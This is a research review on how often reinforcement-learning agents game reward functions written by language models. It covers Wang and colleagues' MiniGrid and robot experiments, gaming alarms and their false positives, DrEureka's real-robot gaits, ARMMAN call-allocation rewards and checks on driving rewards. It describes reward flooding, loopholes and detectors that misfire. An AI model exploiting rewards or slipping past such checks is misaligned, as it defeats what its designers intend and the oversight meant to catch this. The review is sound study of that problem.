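No training study of rewards written by language models appears to have published a gaming rate, the share of generated reward programs that agents exploit. To measure it, researchers need a sample of programs, a task metric that doesn't depend on the reward, and a rule for telling gaming apart from failure to learn. Wang and colleagues come closest, since they trained agents on about ten generated programs for each of 13 tasks and had a rule for flagging possible gaming, but they don't report how many programs agents gamed.

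### What a gaming rate would need

A sample of generated programs may contain duplicates, so a count of gamed programs can include the same flaw twice. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examined a batch that Eureka wrote for a four-legged running robot and found programs that differed only in wording. One had a term called `forward_velocity_reward` and another had `velocity_reward`, with the same logic and amounts.

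Khalifa (2026) points out in *Countdown-Code* that the true reward for a task can be difficult or impossible to compute. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a survey, describes a system that designs rewards for a racing agent without using a task metric during the search. Such a system has no independent score to show that a high reward came from gaming.

The rule for deciding whether a reward was gamed is the hardest part, because an agent with a success rate near zero may have found a loophole or learned nothing. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues' feedback prompt has GPT-4 rewrite the reward function in both cases. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that uses images of the agent's behavior to work out why it failed, since averages of reward components can't show this.

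CARD, the system described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), uses a simpler test. It adds up the reward that a program gives to each of a set of recorded episodes, some successful and some not. If the successful episodes score higher, the program is *order-preserving*. The DoorKey program that gives 0.02 per forward step would fail this test, because an agent that takes 300 forward steps without finishing collects 6 points, while one that finishes quickly collects less than 2.

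CARD uses the test to improve rewards, but it could also help sort failures by cause. If failed episodes earn more than successful ones, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If successful episodes earn more and the agent still fails, the problem is more likely in the learning. The test needs some successful episodes, which may not exist for a hard task, and it can't rank a trick that no agent has tried.

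*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents the largest count of reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning, covering 15,247 episodes from 15 environments. It shows how much the measured frequency depends on the counting rule. The paper defines hacking frequency as the percentage of episodes, rather than reward functions, that show hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma did not study rewards written by language models, and they built three of the environments to provoke hacking.

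Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and mostly agreed with one another. For the other 13,091, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it, a method they acknowledge is circular. Some of the detectors would also flag behavior that isn't gaming. One looks for unusual sequences of actions, and the paper's examples include a navigation agent that takes inefficient paths, which an agent that has learned badly also does. Another flags scores far above the normal range, which an unusually good agent could also reach.

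### Results on 13 tasks

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, write reward functions for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In the one-shot condition, the model wrote one program from a description of the task, and an agent trained on it. The researchers usually repeated this ten times per task, with a new program and random seed each time.

In the refined condition, an agent first trained on the program for a short trial (500 episodes in MiniGrid). The model then received its own code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and wrote a new version. This cycle ran up to three times, stopping early if the success rate reached 95%. A fresh agent then trained on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

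The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes for the MiniGrid tasks on which at least one condition passed 1%:

| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
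| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Generated rewards helped most on tasks with clear intermediate steps, such as fetching a key. Refinement made a large difference on two of these tasks, although the KeyCorridor runs varied widely around their average. The median run reached 100%, but one reached only 19% and another 50%. On the two tasks where a robot arm has to reach a target, generated rewards did somewhat better than the original reward.

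Tasks that agents can already learn without help give better evidence of gaming. The model was prompted to start from the original reward and add bonuses to it. An agent that never received the bonuses would still have the original reward, so it should do about as well as it did without them. A much lower success rate therefore suggests that the bonuses drew the agent towards something else.

This happened on three of the seven tasks in the table. Success on DoorKey 5×5 fell from 99.8% to 85.3%, and the spread between runs suggests that one or two bad programs caused most of the drop. On LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava to reach the goal, success fell by 26 percentage points, and even refined rewards did worse than none. Results varied much less between programs on LavaGap than on the larger DoorKey, so many of the LavaGap programs probably contributed to the drop. Success on FourRooms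 fell by about 7 points, and the hand-written reward did even worse there.

This kind of harm isn't always gaming. A penalty can make an agent too cautious, or extra rewards can distract it from exploring, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the result in FourRooms. They don't report what the agents in LavaGap did instead of reaching the goal.

The LavaGap result also shows that it can be hard to keep the task metric independent of the added reward. An earlier version of the paper reported success rates of 64.3% for one-shot rewards and 88.8% for refined ones, which made LavaGap look like a success for the method. The current version corrects how it counts successes. The rate for agents with no added reward stayed at 64.4%, but the rates for every kind of added reward fell. The earlier version had probably counted the added rewards in its measure of success, so an agent could appear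 to succeed by collecting bonuses.

### What was wrong with the programs

The audit in which Wang and colleagues found reward flooding and misunderstandings of the environment also turned up a third, rarer type of failure:

| Type | What the program does | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | Pays small amounts at every step, which add up to more than the reward for finishing | One of two dominant types |
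| Misunderstanding the environment | Mixes up action numbers or uses information that does not exist | One of two dominant types |
| Weak shaping | Gives bonuses too small to guide the agent | Rare, and harder to label reliably |

The last column is as precise as the paper gets. It gives no counts for the three types, either in total or by task.

Reward flooding is the closest of the three to gaming, and the circling agent in DoorKey is the paper's main example. The model wrote reward-flooding programs even though its prompt included an instruction to give each bonus only once and an explanation of how to do so using the program's memory.

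The paper prints another example for DoorKey 8×8, in which the per-step bonus is for holding the key. This is the relevant part, slightly simplified:

```
if key_picked_up and not door_opened and "key" in carrying:
    shaped_reward += 0.01      # paid at every step
if step_count > max_steps * 0.8:
    shaped_reward -= 0.02      # late penalty
```

At the discount factor used in training, holding the key indefinitely is worth almost 1 point, close to what the agent would get for opening the door and then walking to the goal. Opening the door gives a one-time reward of 0.25 and ends the holding bonus. In the short trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time.

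The gaming alarm presumably didn't go off here, because it requires a success rate below 20%. By the paper's thresholds, the other two warnings couldn't have appeared either. The model removed the bonus anyway. Every refinement prompt includes a fixed list of common mistakes, and the first item advises against per-step bonuses, which may have been enough to prompt the change. The success rate in trials rose to 67% and then 78%, and an agent fully trained on the final program reached 99%.

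Wang and colleagues credit part of this improvement to new code that tracks how far the agent has moved across the grid. In the final program they print, this code has no effect on the reward:

```
if current_x > state["max_x_before_door"]:
    state["max_x_before_door"] = current_x
```

The revised code records the furthest position but never rewards the agent for reaching it. The changes that do affect the reward remove the holding bonus, raise the door bonus from 0.25 to 0.3, and replace the late penalty with a deduction of 0.05 per step once the agent has spent more than 60 steps in the same place. Because the code is readable, a reader can correct the paper's explanation of why the reward worked.

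### How many failures could be gaming

The published averages give a rough upper limit on how often rewards were gamed in one task, DoorKey 8×8. One-shot success rates there had a mean of 58.3% and a standard deviation of 47.3 points. A spread that wide is only possible if most runs ended near 0% or near 100%, so about four of the ten programs must have mostly failed. Gaming accounts for some of those four, and misunderstandings may account for others.

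Wang and colleagues also tested whether the failures came from the programs or from chance in training. The success rate varied by only 0.3 points when they trained agents on one DoorKey 8×8 program with ten random seeds, but by 47.5 points when they kept the seed and changed the program. Across every combination of five programs and five seeds, differences between programs explained 96% of the variation on DoorKey 8×8, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

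For a task like this, one training run per program might be enough to estimate a gaming rate. KeyCorridor would need more runs, because differences between programs explained only about half of the variation there. The rest came from interactions between program and seed, or from other noise, so the same program could work in one run and fail in the next.

On DoorKey 8×8, increasing training from 3,000 to 4,500 episodes left one-shot success almost unchanged, at 57.9%, so too little training doesn't seem to explain the failures. On KeyCorridor, the same increase raised the average from 31.2% to 54.8%. Results on KeyCorridor vary a lot, but some agents that failed at 3,000 episodes may just have needed more training, and counting them as gaming would have overstated the rate of gaming.

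Wang and colleagues have released the generated programs and the logs for each run. Someone could use these to label the failures and calculate how often the rewards were gamed, at least for Haiku 4.5 on these tasks.

### What refinement adds

The rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey looks like strong evidence that a model can repair a gamed reward once it knows what went wrong. But the refined condition differed from the one-shot condition in several ways. The model got more attempts, saw results from training, and received the list of common mistakes as well as the warnings. Wang and colleagues separated some of these by changing what the refinement prompt contained:

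| Feedback to the model | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

With only the numbers, the model did little better than one-shot on DoorKey and worse on KeyCorridor. The list of mistakes accounts for most of the improvement. The automatic warnings, the only part that points out faults in a particular program, added 10 and 16 points. With ten runs per condition, either difference could be chance.

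If most of the benefit of refinement comes from a fixed list, the model could have that list from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this with a better one-shot prompt that contained the list and a full description of the environment. They compared it with refinement on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, using Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect of refinement varied between models and tasks. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, which is necessary because each additional test raises the chance of a false positive.

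This considerably weakens the case for diagnosis, although ten runs per condition may be too few to detect a moderate effect, especially on KeyCorridor. It also means the one-shot failure rates in the main results depend partly on the prompt, so a gaming rate based on the first prompt could be much higher than one based on the second.

Choosing among several programs worked about as well as repairing one. When the researchers generated three programs, tried each briefly and fully trained an agent on the best, success reached 92.3% on DoorKey 8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. They also tried a small search in the style of Eureka, with two initial programs and two revisions that used only the numbers. It matched the refinement method in calls to the model and in total training, and got slightly better average results:

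| Method | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement with warnings | 94.6% | 46.5% |
| Small search | 98.4% | 61.7% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The more striking number is the 46.5% for refinement on KeyCorridor, where the main experiment had found 86.7%.

Another experiment tested reward programs in MiniGrid with and without access to short descriptions of events, such as the agent picking up a key. Removing the descriptions barely affected the score on DoorKey but raised it on KeyCorridor from 55.2% to 86.8%, with five runs each. Wang and colleagues looked at the programs and concluded that the descriptions had led the model to reward progress with irrelevant objects. More readable inputs may therefore have produced worse rewards, though a difference of 30 points isn't unusual for this task.

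### When the gaming alarm is wrong

The alarm, which is triggered by high reward and low success, cannot show whether agents gamed the reward on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks reward speed and have no finish line, so the software recorded a success rate of zero for every agent. With average rewards around 2,000, the alarm went off in every round, however well the agent ran.

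The model responded by removing terms that had been helping. On HalfCheetah, agents trained on the refined rewards scored 2,040 on average, compared with 2,190 for one-shot rewards. Wang and colleagues then replaced the alarm with a check for whether the score was falling or had stopped rising. This eliminated the false warnings and raised the average to 2,215, statistically indistinguishable from the one-shot result. On Hopper, changing the reward mattered less than training time. Agents with the original reward reached 882 when they trained for as many episodes as the refinement method used in total. Agents with refined rewards reached 525 with the faulty alarm and 472 with the new check, which had a shorter final run.

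Anyone who estimated a gaming rate by counting alarms would get 100% on these two tasks, without a single confirmed case.

Wang and colleagues suspect false alarms on KeyCorridor too. When they switched the gaming alarm off, average success rose from 71% to 100%. But each average comes from only three runs, and another result from the same experiment suggests that these averages are very noisy. Switching off a different warning, for agents that have stopped improving, lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning can only appear after 1,000 trial episodes and the trials lasted 500. If success can fall 53 points when an inactive warning is switched off, a 29-point rise is weak evidence about the alarm.

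Changing the alarm's thresholds didn't give a clear answer either. With a higher reward cutoff, results were better on DoorKey and worse on KeyCorridor, again with large differences between runs. The researchers kept the original values, which they describe as settings for these experiments. They don't claim that these values mark the boundary of reward hacking.

### Correlation between reward and success

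A 2025 student project from a Stanford course studied the same problem by calculating the correlation, across test episodes, between the total reward and whether the robot succeeded. The students called this correlation alignment. GPT-4o wrote the rewards for two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to pick up an object and move it. In the other, FetchSlide, it had to push a puck so that it slid to a target.

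The first column of results for each task is for GPT-4o's first program, and the second is for a program refined in the style of Eureka:

| Measure | Pick and place, first | Pick and place, refined | FetchSlide, first | FetchSlide, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 37% | 52% | 14% | 64% |
| Reward–success correlation | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Overly forceful actions | 34.1% | 15.5% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
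| Overly abrupt changes of action | 31.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

The students interpreted the 0.28 as a sign that an agent could raise its reward on FetchSlide without reliably doing the task. The reward itself makes this doubtful. At each step, it was minus the distance between the puck and the target, with a small penalty for large actions:

r = −distance − 0.01 × ‖a‖

An agent earns the most reward by moving the puck to the target quickly and leaving it there, which is also the task. There was no bonus for success, so a near miss earned almost as much as a hit. With 14 successes in 100 episodes and many near misses, the correlation would be low even for an agent that wasn't gaming the reward but hadn't learned to hit the target.

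The correlation also depends on the policy that produced the episodes. The refined policy succeeded far more often, so part of the rise to 0.87 may come from a different mix of episodes. To show gaming, the students would have needed failed episodes that earned more than successful ones, or a policy that earned a high reward and still failed. They didn't report either.

Their results are more useful as evidence that a well-aligned reward can still fail in other ways. They tried three methods for preventing gaming or unsafe movement on the pick-and-place task, starting from a success rate of 52%:

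| Method | Success rate | Correlation | Forceful actions | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest of three generated rewards at each step | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Subtract penalties for rough movement | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| Keep the policy close to one trained on a sparse reward | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The first two rewards had almost perfect correlations but taught the robot almost nothing. Such high correlations mean little when they depend on three or four successes. The second reward was meant to make movement gentler, but more than half of the robot's actions were too forceful. The third reward had the lowest correlation and worked far better, though the robot moved much more abruptly.

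The project was small, with two tasks and only a few reward programs, too few to estimate how often generated rewards are gamed. The students concluded that most of the generated rewards were reasonably well aligned, which they hadn't expected, and that researchers should measure gaming, failure to learn and unsafe behaviour separately.

### Tests that come too early

Many systems save computing time by testing a reward program in a short training run. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines when such tests can be trusted. The researchers paused training at several points and made identical copies of the agent each time. Each copy trained briefly on a different reward, and the researchers compared the copies on the same task metric. Because the copies started with the same skills, differences between them should mostly come from the rewards.

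The main experiment compared three rewards, none generated by a language model, for opening a cabinet with a simulated robot arm. One gave frequent feedback for early progress, another followed the task closely, and the third was an alternative to the second. While the agent was still weak, the ranking of the rewards was unstable or favoured the one for early progress. Later, a different reward consistently ranked first.

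A program that looks best in an early test can therefore be the wrong one for the rest of training. The reverse can happen too, because a good reward may look useless to an agent that hasn't yet reached the situations where it pays. On the cabinet task, the best approach was to use both kinds of reward in turn. The scores below measure how well the agent sustained success, averaged over eight runs:

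| Training | Highest score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Early-progress reward first, then a switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same, with the first stage twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Wu and colleagues also tried three simple rules that automatically picked whichever reward seemed to be working at that point in training. Agents trained this way peaked at between 0.051 and 0.113, lower than agents that never switched rewards.

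The paper repeats part of the study with two sets of rewards written by language models. It gives "flip rates" of 0.875 and 0.5, which seem to mean that the winning program changed during training in seven of eight runs for one set and four of eight for the other. Starting with an early-progress reward raised the highest score from 0.145 to 0.207 in the first set and from 0.211 to 0.639 in the second. These runs followed a reduced protocol. For one follow-up test, the paper gives a score of 0.298 in one place and 0.125 in another, for what appears to be the same five runs.

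There is little evidence beyond this task. Every method reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task. Wu and colleagues warn that a reward for early progress may later stop matching the task. A reward program could then pass a short test and be gamed later, but they don't report whether any agent gamed a reward this way.

The trial runs in Wang and colleagues' experiments may have had the same weakness. On KeyCorridor, refinement led to 49% success with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. On DoorKey 8×8, one of the three runs with 300-episode trials ended with no successes. Three runs per setting is very few for tasks this variable, but the results fit the idea that feedback is misleading if it comes from too early in the agent's training.

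Even a gaming rate measured over a long test can miss flaws that appear only when the environment changes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a reward built from four general-purpose drives by an automatic search rather than a language model. The reward helped agents on the tasks used in the search and on one new task. When the researchers gave the agents a reset action that had not existed during the search, learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than those trained on the task reward alone.

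## Reports from robots and public health programmes

Outside controlled experiments, the evidence on generated rewards comes from individual cases. These can show that a failure is possible, what it looks like and sometimes what caused it, but not how often it happens, because researchers choose which cases to write up and often don't publish failed runs.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects stories of this kind. In one, a benchmark rewards a simulated humanoid for walking forward as fast as possible, and normally ends the episode when the humanoid's body drops too low. Researchers removed that cutoff and searched for a variety of gaits, and the humanoid learned to walk without using its feet. Someone reading only the reward function would not have known that the cutoff ruled out this gait. The story is memorable because it is unusual, so it is weak evidence of how often searches end this way.

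### A robot dog that dragged its hip

Eureka picks the reward program whose policy scores highest in simulation. On a real robot this can backfire, because a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, adapted the system for real robots in three stages:

1. GPT-4 writes and revises rewards as in Eureka, but the task description now includes a safety instruction.
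2. The system runs the best policy in altered simulations, changing one physical property at a time, such as friction. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that property.
3. GPT-4 decides which properties to vary during training and by how much, within those limits. It writes 16 sets of ranges, and the system trains a policy on each.

Varying the physics in this way, called *domain randomisation*, prepares a policy for differences between the simulator and the world.

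The main test used a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to run at 2 metres per second. Without the safety instruction, the prompt asked only for that speed, and GPT-4's final reward was roughly:

```
total = exp(-(speed - 2)**2 / 2) - 0.25*action_change - 0.25*turning_speed
```

The safety instruction asked for a steady torso about 0.34 metres high, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The resulting program has a term for each request:

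```
pace   = exp(-abs(speed - 2))
height = exp(-5 * abs(torso_height - 0.34))
level  = exp(-5 * tilt)
limits = 0 if any_joint_past_limit else 1
smooth = exp(-0.1 * action_change)
total  = pace * height * level * limits * smooth
```

The program multiplies its terms, so speed can't make up for bad posture. A torso 14 centimetres too low halves the reward, and a joint past its limit reduces it to zero.

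Ma and colleagues compared the rewards written with and without the safety instruction, using no domain randomisation. In simulation, the policy trained without the instruction was faster, at 1.83 metres per second against 1.70, but the robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real track, the robot fell on its face at the starting line with that policy and averaged 1.21 metres per second with the other.

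The problem did not show up in the simulated speed, but anyone watching the simulated robot could have seen it. The code helps explain it, since nothing in the shorter program rewards keeping the body off the ground. Ma and colleagues similarly explain that a general smoothness term does not rule out awkward movement.

The safety instruction didn't change the task metric, which still measured only how close the robot was to its target speed. At the average speeds above, the dragging gait scores about 0.89 per step and the safer one about 0.70, so a search that compared both programs would have kept the one that produced the dragging gait. The instruction helps by changing what GPT-4 writes, but the selection step can still favour programs with weaker safety terms.

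*RDA* cites this work as showing that safety-aware prompting makes rewards less hackable, which is a broad conclusion to draw from comparing one final reward program per prompt. The instruction also depended on people who already knew how high the torso should be and which movements to avoid. The dragging policy reached nearly the right speed in simulation, so it is better described as doing the task in an unwanted way than as collecting reward without doing it.

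### When the reward was not the cause

The real-robot results also include failures that no one could have found in the reward code:

| Training setup | Real speed (m/s) | Distance on a 5 m track |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 | 4.64 m |
| DrEureka, best of 16 policies | 1.83 | 5.00 m |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 m |
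| DrEureka's reward, ranges written without the limits from stage 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 m |

The last three setups in the table use the same reward function as the DrEureka average. In the final one, GPT-4 received the names of the physical properties but not the limits, and 15 of the 16 policies produced jerky, dangerous movements. Many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Giving GPT-4 the limits fixed this, so an engineer would not have found the cause by examining the reward function.

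The average is the fairer figure to compare with the hand-designed setup, because Ma and colleagues found the best policy only by testing all 16 on the robot. They list having no way to choose a policy beforehand as a limitation.

In a second task, a robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, compared with 3.24 for the hand-designed setup. DrEureka policies averaged 4.67 radians but dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, whereas the hand-designed one held it for the full 20 seconds.

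Reading the two rewards suggests one reason for the gap. The hand-written reward stops increasing at 0.25 radians per second, which comes to 5 radians in 20 seconds. GPT-4's keeps increasing:

| Rotation speed (radians per second) | GPT-4's rotation reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Very high | just under 1.25 |

Ma and colleagues write that the policy is not explicitly rewarded for exceeding 0.25, but the program they print does reward it. The reward levels off, which is useful because the simulator sometimes outputs extreme rotation speeds. If the reward grew without limit, the agent would have been rewarded for those errors.

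The team then tried a task with no existing reward function to copy, balancing the four-legged robot on a yoga ball. The simulator could model only a rigid ball, so the team told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one was soft and bouncy. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the lab, and for more than four minutes outdoors with its speed limited.

### Who gets a call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers also phone some of them to keep them listening, but there are far more mothers than the workers can call. In two studies, Gemini Pro, a Google language model, wrote reward functions that determine who gets these calls. Both studies ran simulations with ARMMAN's data, and neither used the generated rewards in the actual programme.

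The studies treat the problem as a *restless multi-armed bandit*. Each mother is an "arm" with two states, engaged (s = 1) or not engaged (s = 0). The bandit is called restless because her state can change from week to week whether or not anyone calls, though a call changes the odds of moving between states. The default reward is s, so it counts every engaged mother equally.

To favour the oldest mothers, a planner could use this reward, which Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, took as the intended meaning of one prompt:

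R = 0.1s + 2s × (oldest age group)

Suppose a call raises a younger mother's chance of being engaged by 20 percentage points, and raises the chance for one of the oldest mothers by 5. If we ignore later weeks, these calls are worth 0.20 and 0.05 under the default reward, so the younger mother has priority. Under the new reward they are worth 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 and 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.105, so the older mother has priority, although the call helps her less. If the number of calls is fixed, calling her means that another mother doesn't get a call.

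In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They ranked mothers by the *Whittle index*, which extends this calculation to later weeks. The mothers' features and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but the effects of calls were synthetic because there were too few real calls to estimate these effects well.

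When the prompt asked to prioritise mothers with low incomes, their engagement rose, but engagement among highly educated mothers fell. Income and education are correlated, so shifting calls towards low-income mothers left fewer for highly educated ones. A reader could not predict this from a reward that mentions only income without also knowing who the mothers are and how they respond to calls.

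Verma and colleagues measured such shifts by totalling engagement at each level of education, age or income under the default reward and under the new one. They then compared the two distributions using the *earth mover's distance*. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

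### Choosing between candidate rewards

Behari and colleagues had no task metric during the search. Their system simulated each candidate reward and showed the language model how engagement was distributed across groups. The model then picked the candidate that best matched the request and used it as an example for the next round. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the intended reward scores 1, the final rewards averaged 0.93. The first attempts averaged 0.87 and the default reward 0.57.

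Verma and colleagues found that this way of choosing worked poorly when a prompt named two groups. The model sometimes chose a reward that was worse for both groups than another candidate. They therefore gave the choice to a separate program, called an adjudicator, which scores each candidate on every goal in the request. The user decides whether to add the scores, multiply them, or use only the lowest.

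A user can also ask the adjudicator to limit shifts in features that the request doesn't mention. The table shows results for the ARMMAN-based simulations, using the sum:

| How the system chose the reward | Gain for the favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model, told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator, also scoring shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 |

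Telling the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gain. Scoring the shifts directly cut them by about two-thirds. Some of that improvement is expected, because the adjudicator chose rewards using the same distance measure later used to judge them. Oddly, the favoured groups also gained more when the adjudicator had an extra goal. The most likely explanation is that its scores for those groups only approximate the gain in the table.

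Favouring a group reduced total engagement by 6.2% with the language model's choices and by 5.4% with the adjudicator's. The loss shrank to 3.9% when the adjudicator also scored total engagement.

### Mistakes that reading does catch

Other mistakes in these studies are easy to see in the code, unlike unintended shifts, which are invisible there. One of Behari and colleagues' prompts concerned "technically challenged" mothers, meaning those who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. The model's first program also included mothers who were illiterate or received calls in the evening. After revision, it favoured only mothers who used their husband's phone and had certain organisational affiliations.

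Behari and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguous prompt and suggest that such cases may need human feedback. The simulated outcomes couldn't show what the phrase meant. The code at least shows how the model interpreted it, so the person who wrote the prompt can object if they meant something else.

Verma and colleagues print an even simpler mistake without commenting on it. Asked to focus on young mothers, the model wrote:

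```
state * agent_feats[7]
```

In the prompt's list of features, number 7 means that a mother's schooling ended between sixth and ninth grade, and numbers 0 and 1 are the two youngest age groups. A reader can catch the error in seconds, but only by checking the code against the list.

Another candidate, written for a request to favour highly educated mothers, subtracts education features and never uses `state`. Its reward is the same whether or not a mother is engaged, so no call can change it. A reader can see this flaw in the code, and the model also rejected the candidate after comparing the simulated outcomes.

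### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

Field reports of generated rewards are still rare. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (March 2025) reported one known use of Eureka on a real walking robot and none for handling objects, although a real robot had already turned a cube using DrEureka. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses language models to propose formal rules for a robot's gait, but tests them only in simulation.

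Reward code depends on measurements, which Zhang and colleagues point out are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable on physical robots. *Text2Touch* (2025) avoids this problem by using its rewards only in simulation. A "teacher" policy learns there with full information, and a "student" then learns to imitate it using only touch and the robot's sense of its own position. The simulator had more than 70 variables, compared with about 10 in Eureka's original examples, and the language models often made mistakes with them. Listing every variable's name and type in the prompt greatly reduced the number of programs that failed.

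*ENPIRE* (2026) computes rewards on the real robot, which is harder. Coding agents receive a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and write a program that distinguishes them. For inserting a pin, the program checks visual alignment, the height of the robot's hand and the estimated force. For inserting a zip tie, it uses two camera views to prevent false positives like the one the simulated hand produced by hovering between the camera and the object.

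The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports that human feedback helps build that system's checks, resets and safety limits before the agents start changing the robot's training. If the robot leaves its permitted range of movement, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets, which limits the damage a faulty reward can do.

CARD's test, which checks whether successful episodes earn more reward than failed ones, also works on recordings from a real robot. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), people remotely controlled a robot through successful and failed attempts at three tasks, and the generated rewards scored the success higher in about 96.5% of success–failure pairs. But all the recorded failures came from human operators, so the test didn't cover ways a trained policy might earn high reward without completing the task.

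Even the number of real-world successes depends on who or what judges them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 13 vision-language systems that judge whether a robot has succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also cites an analysis of robot programs in which about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a faulty success test, which either required something that wasn't in the instruction or contradicted it.

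## Studies of people and models checking reward functions

People found many of the flaws described so far by reading a single program closely, often after training had gone wrong. These cases show that reading can reveal flaws, but not how reliably. A few studies have tested more systematically how well experts, practitioners and language models check reward functions. In most of these studies, people had written the reward functions, and some of the functions were far simpler than the programs GPT-4 writes.

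### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from 19 published papers on self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. They applied eight checks:

| Check | Question to ask | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 did, and perhaps 2 more |
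| Order of preference | Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 got a simple case wrong |
| Risk tolerance | How often can the car crash before staying parked scores better? | All 9 allowed far too many crashes |
| Loopholes | Does bad behaviour that the agent has learned earn more reward? | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | No count |
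| Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent did well? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem. The other four are warnings that it needs a closer look.

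The first check applies to rewards for behaviour that usually, but not always, goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. One paper's reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another team admitted that its cars missed the best line around a track because the reward kept them in the centre.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate scored the crash higher. This can happen when rewards for progress outweigh the penalty for a collision. For example, if a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for crashing, a crash halfway through a 10-kilometre trip leaves it with 2 points, while the parked car has none.

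A reward function can pass this test and still tolerate too many crashes, which is why the third check looks for a break-even point. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. The equation becomes 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 5 × 10 + 5 = 55 kilometres.

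Knox and colleagues compared such distances with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the agents may have faced somewhat different trade-offs.

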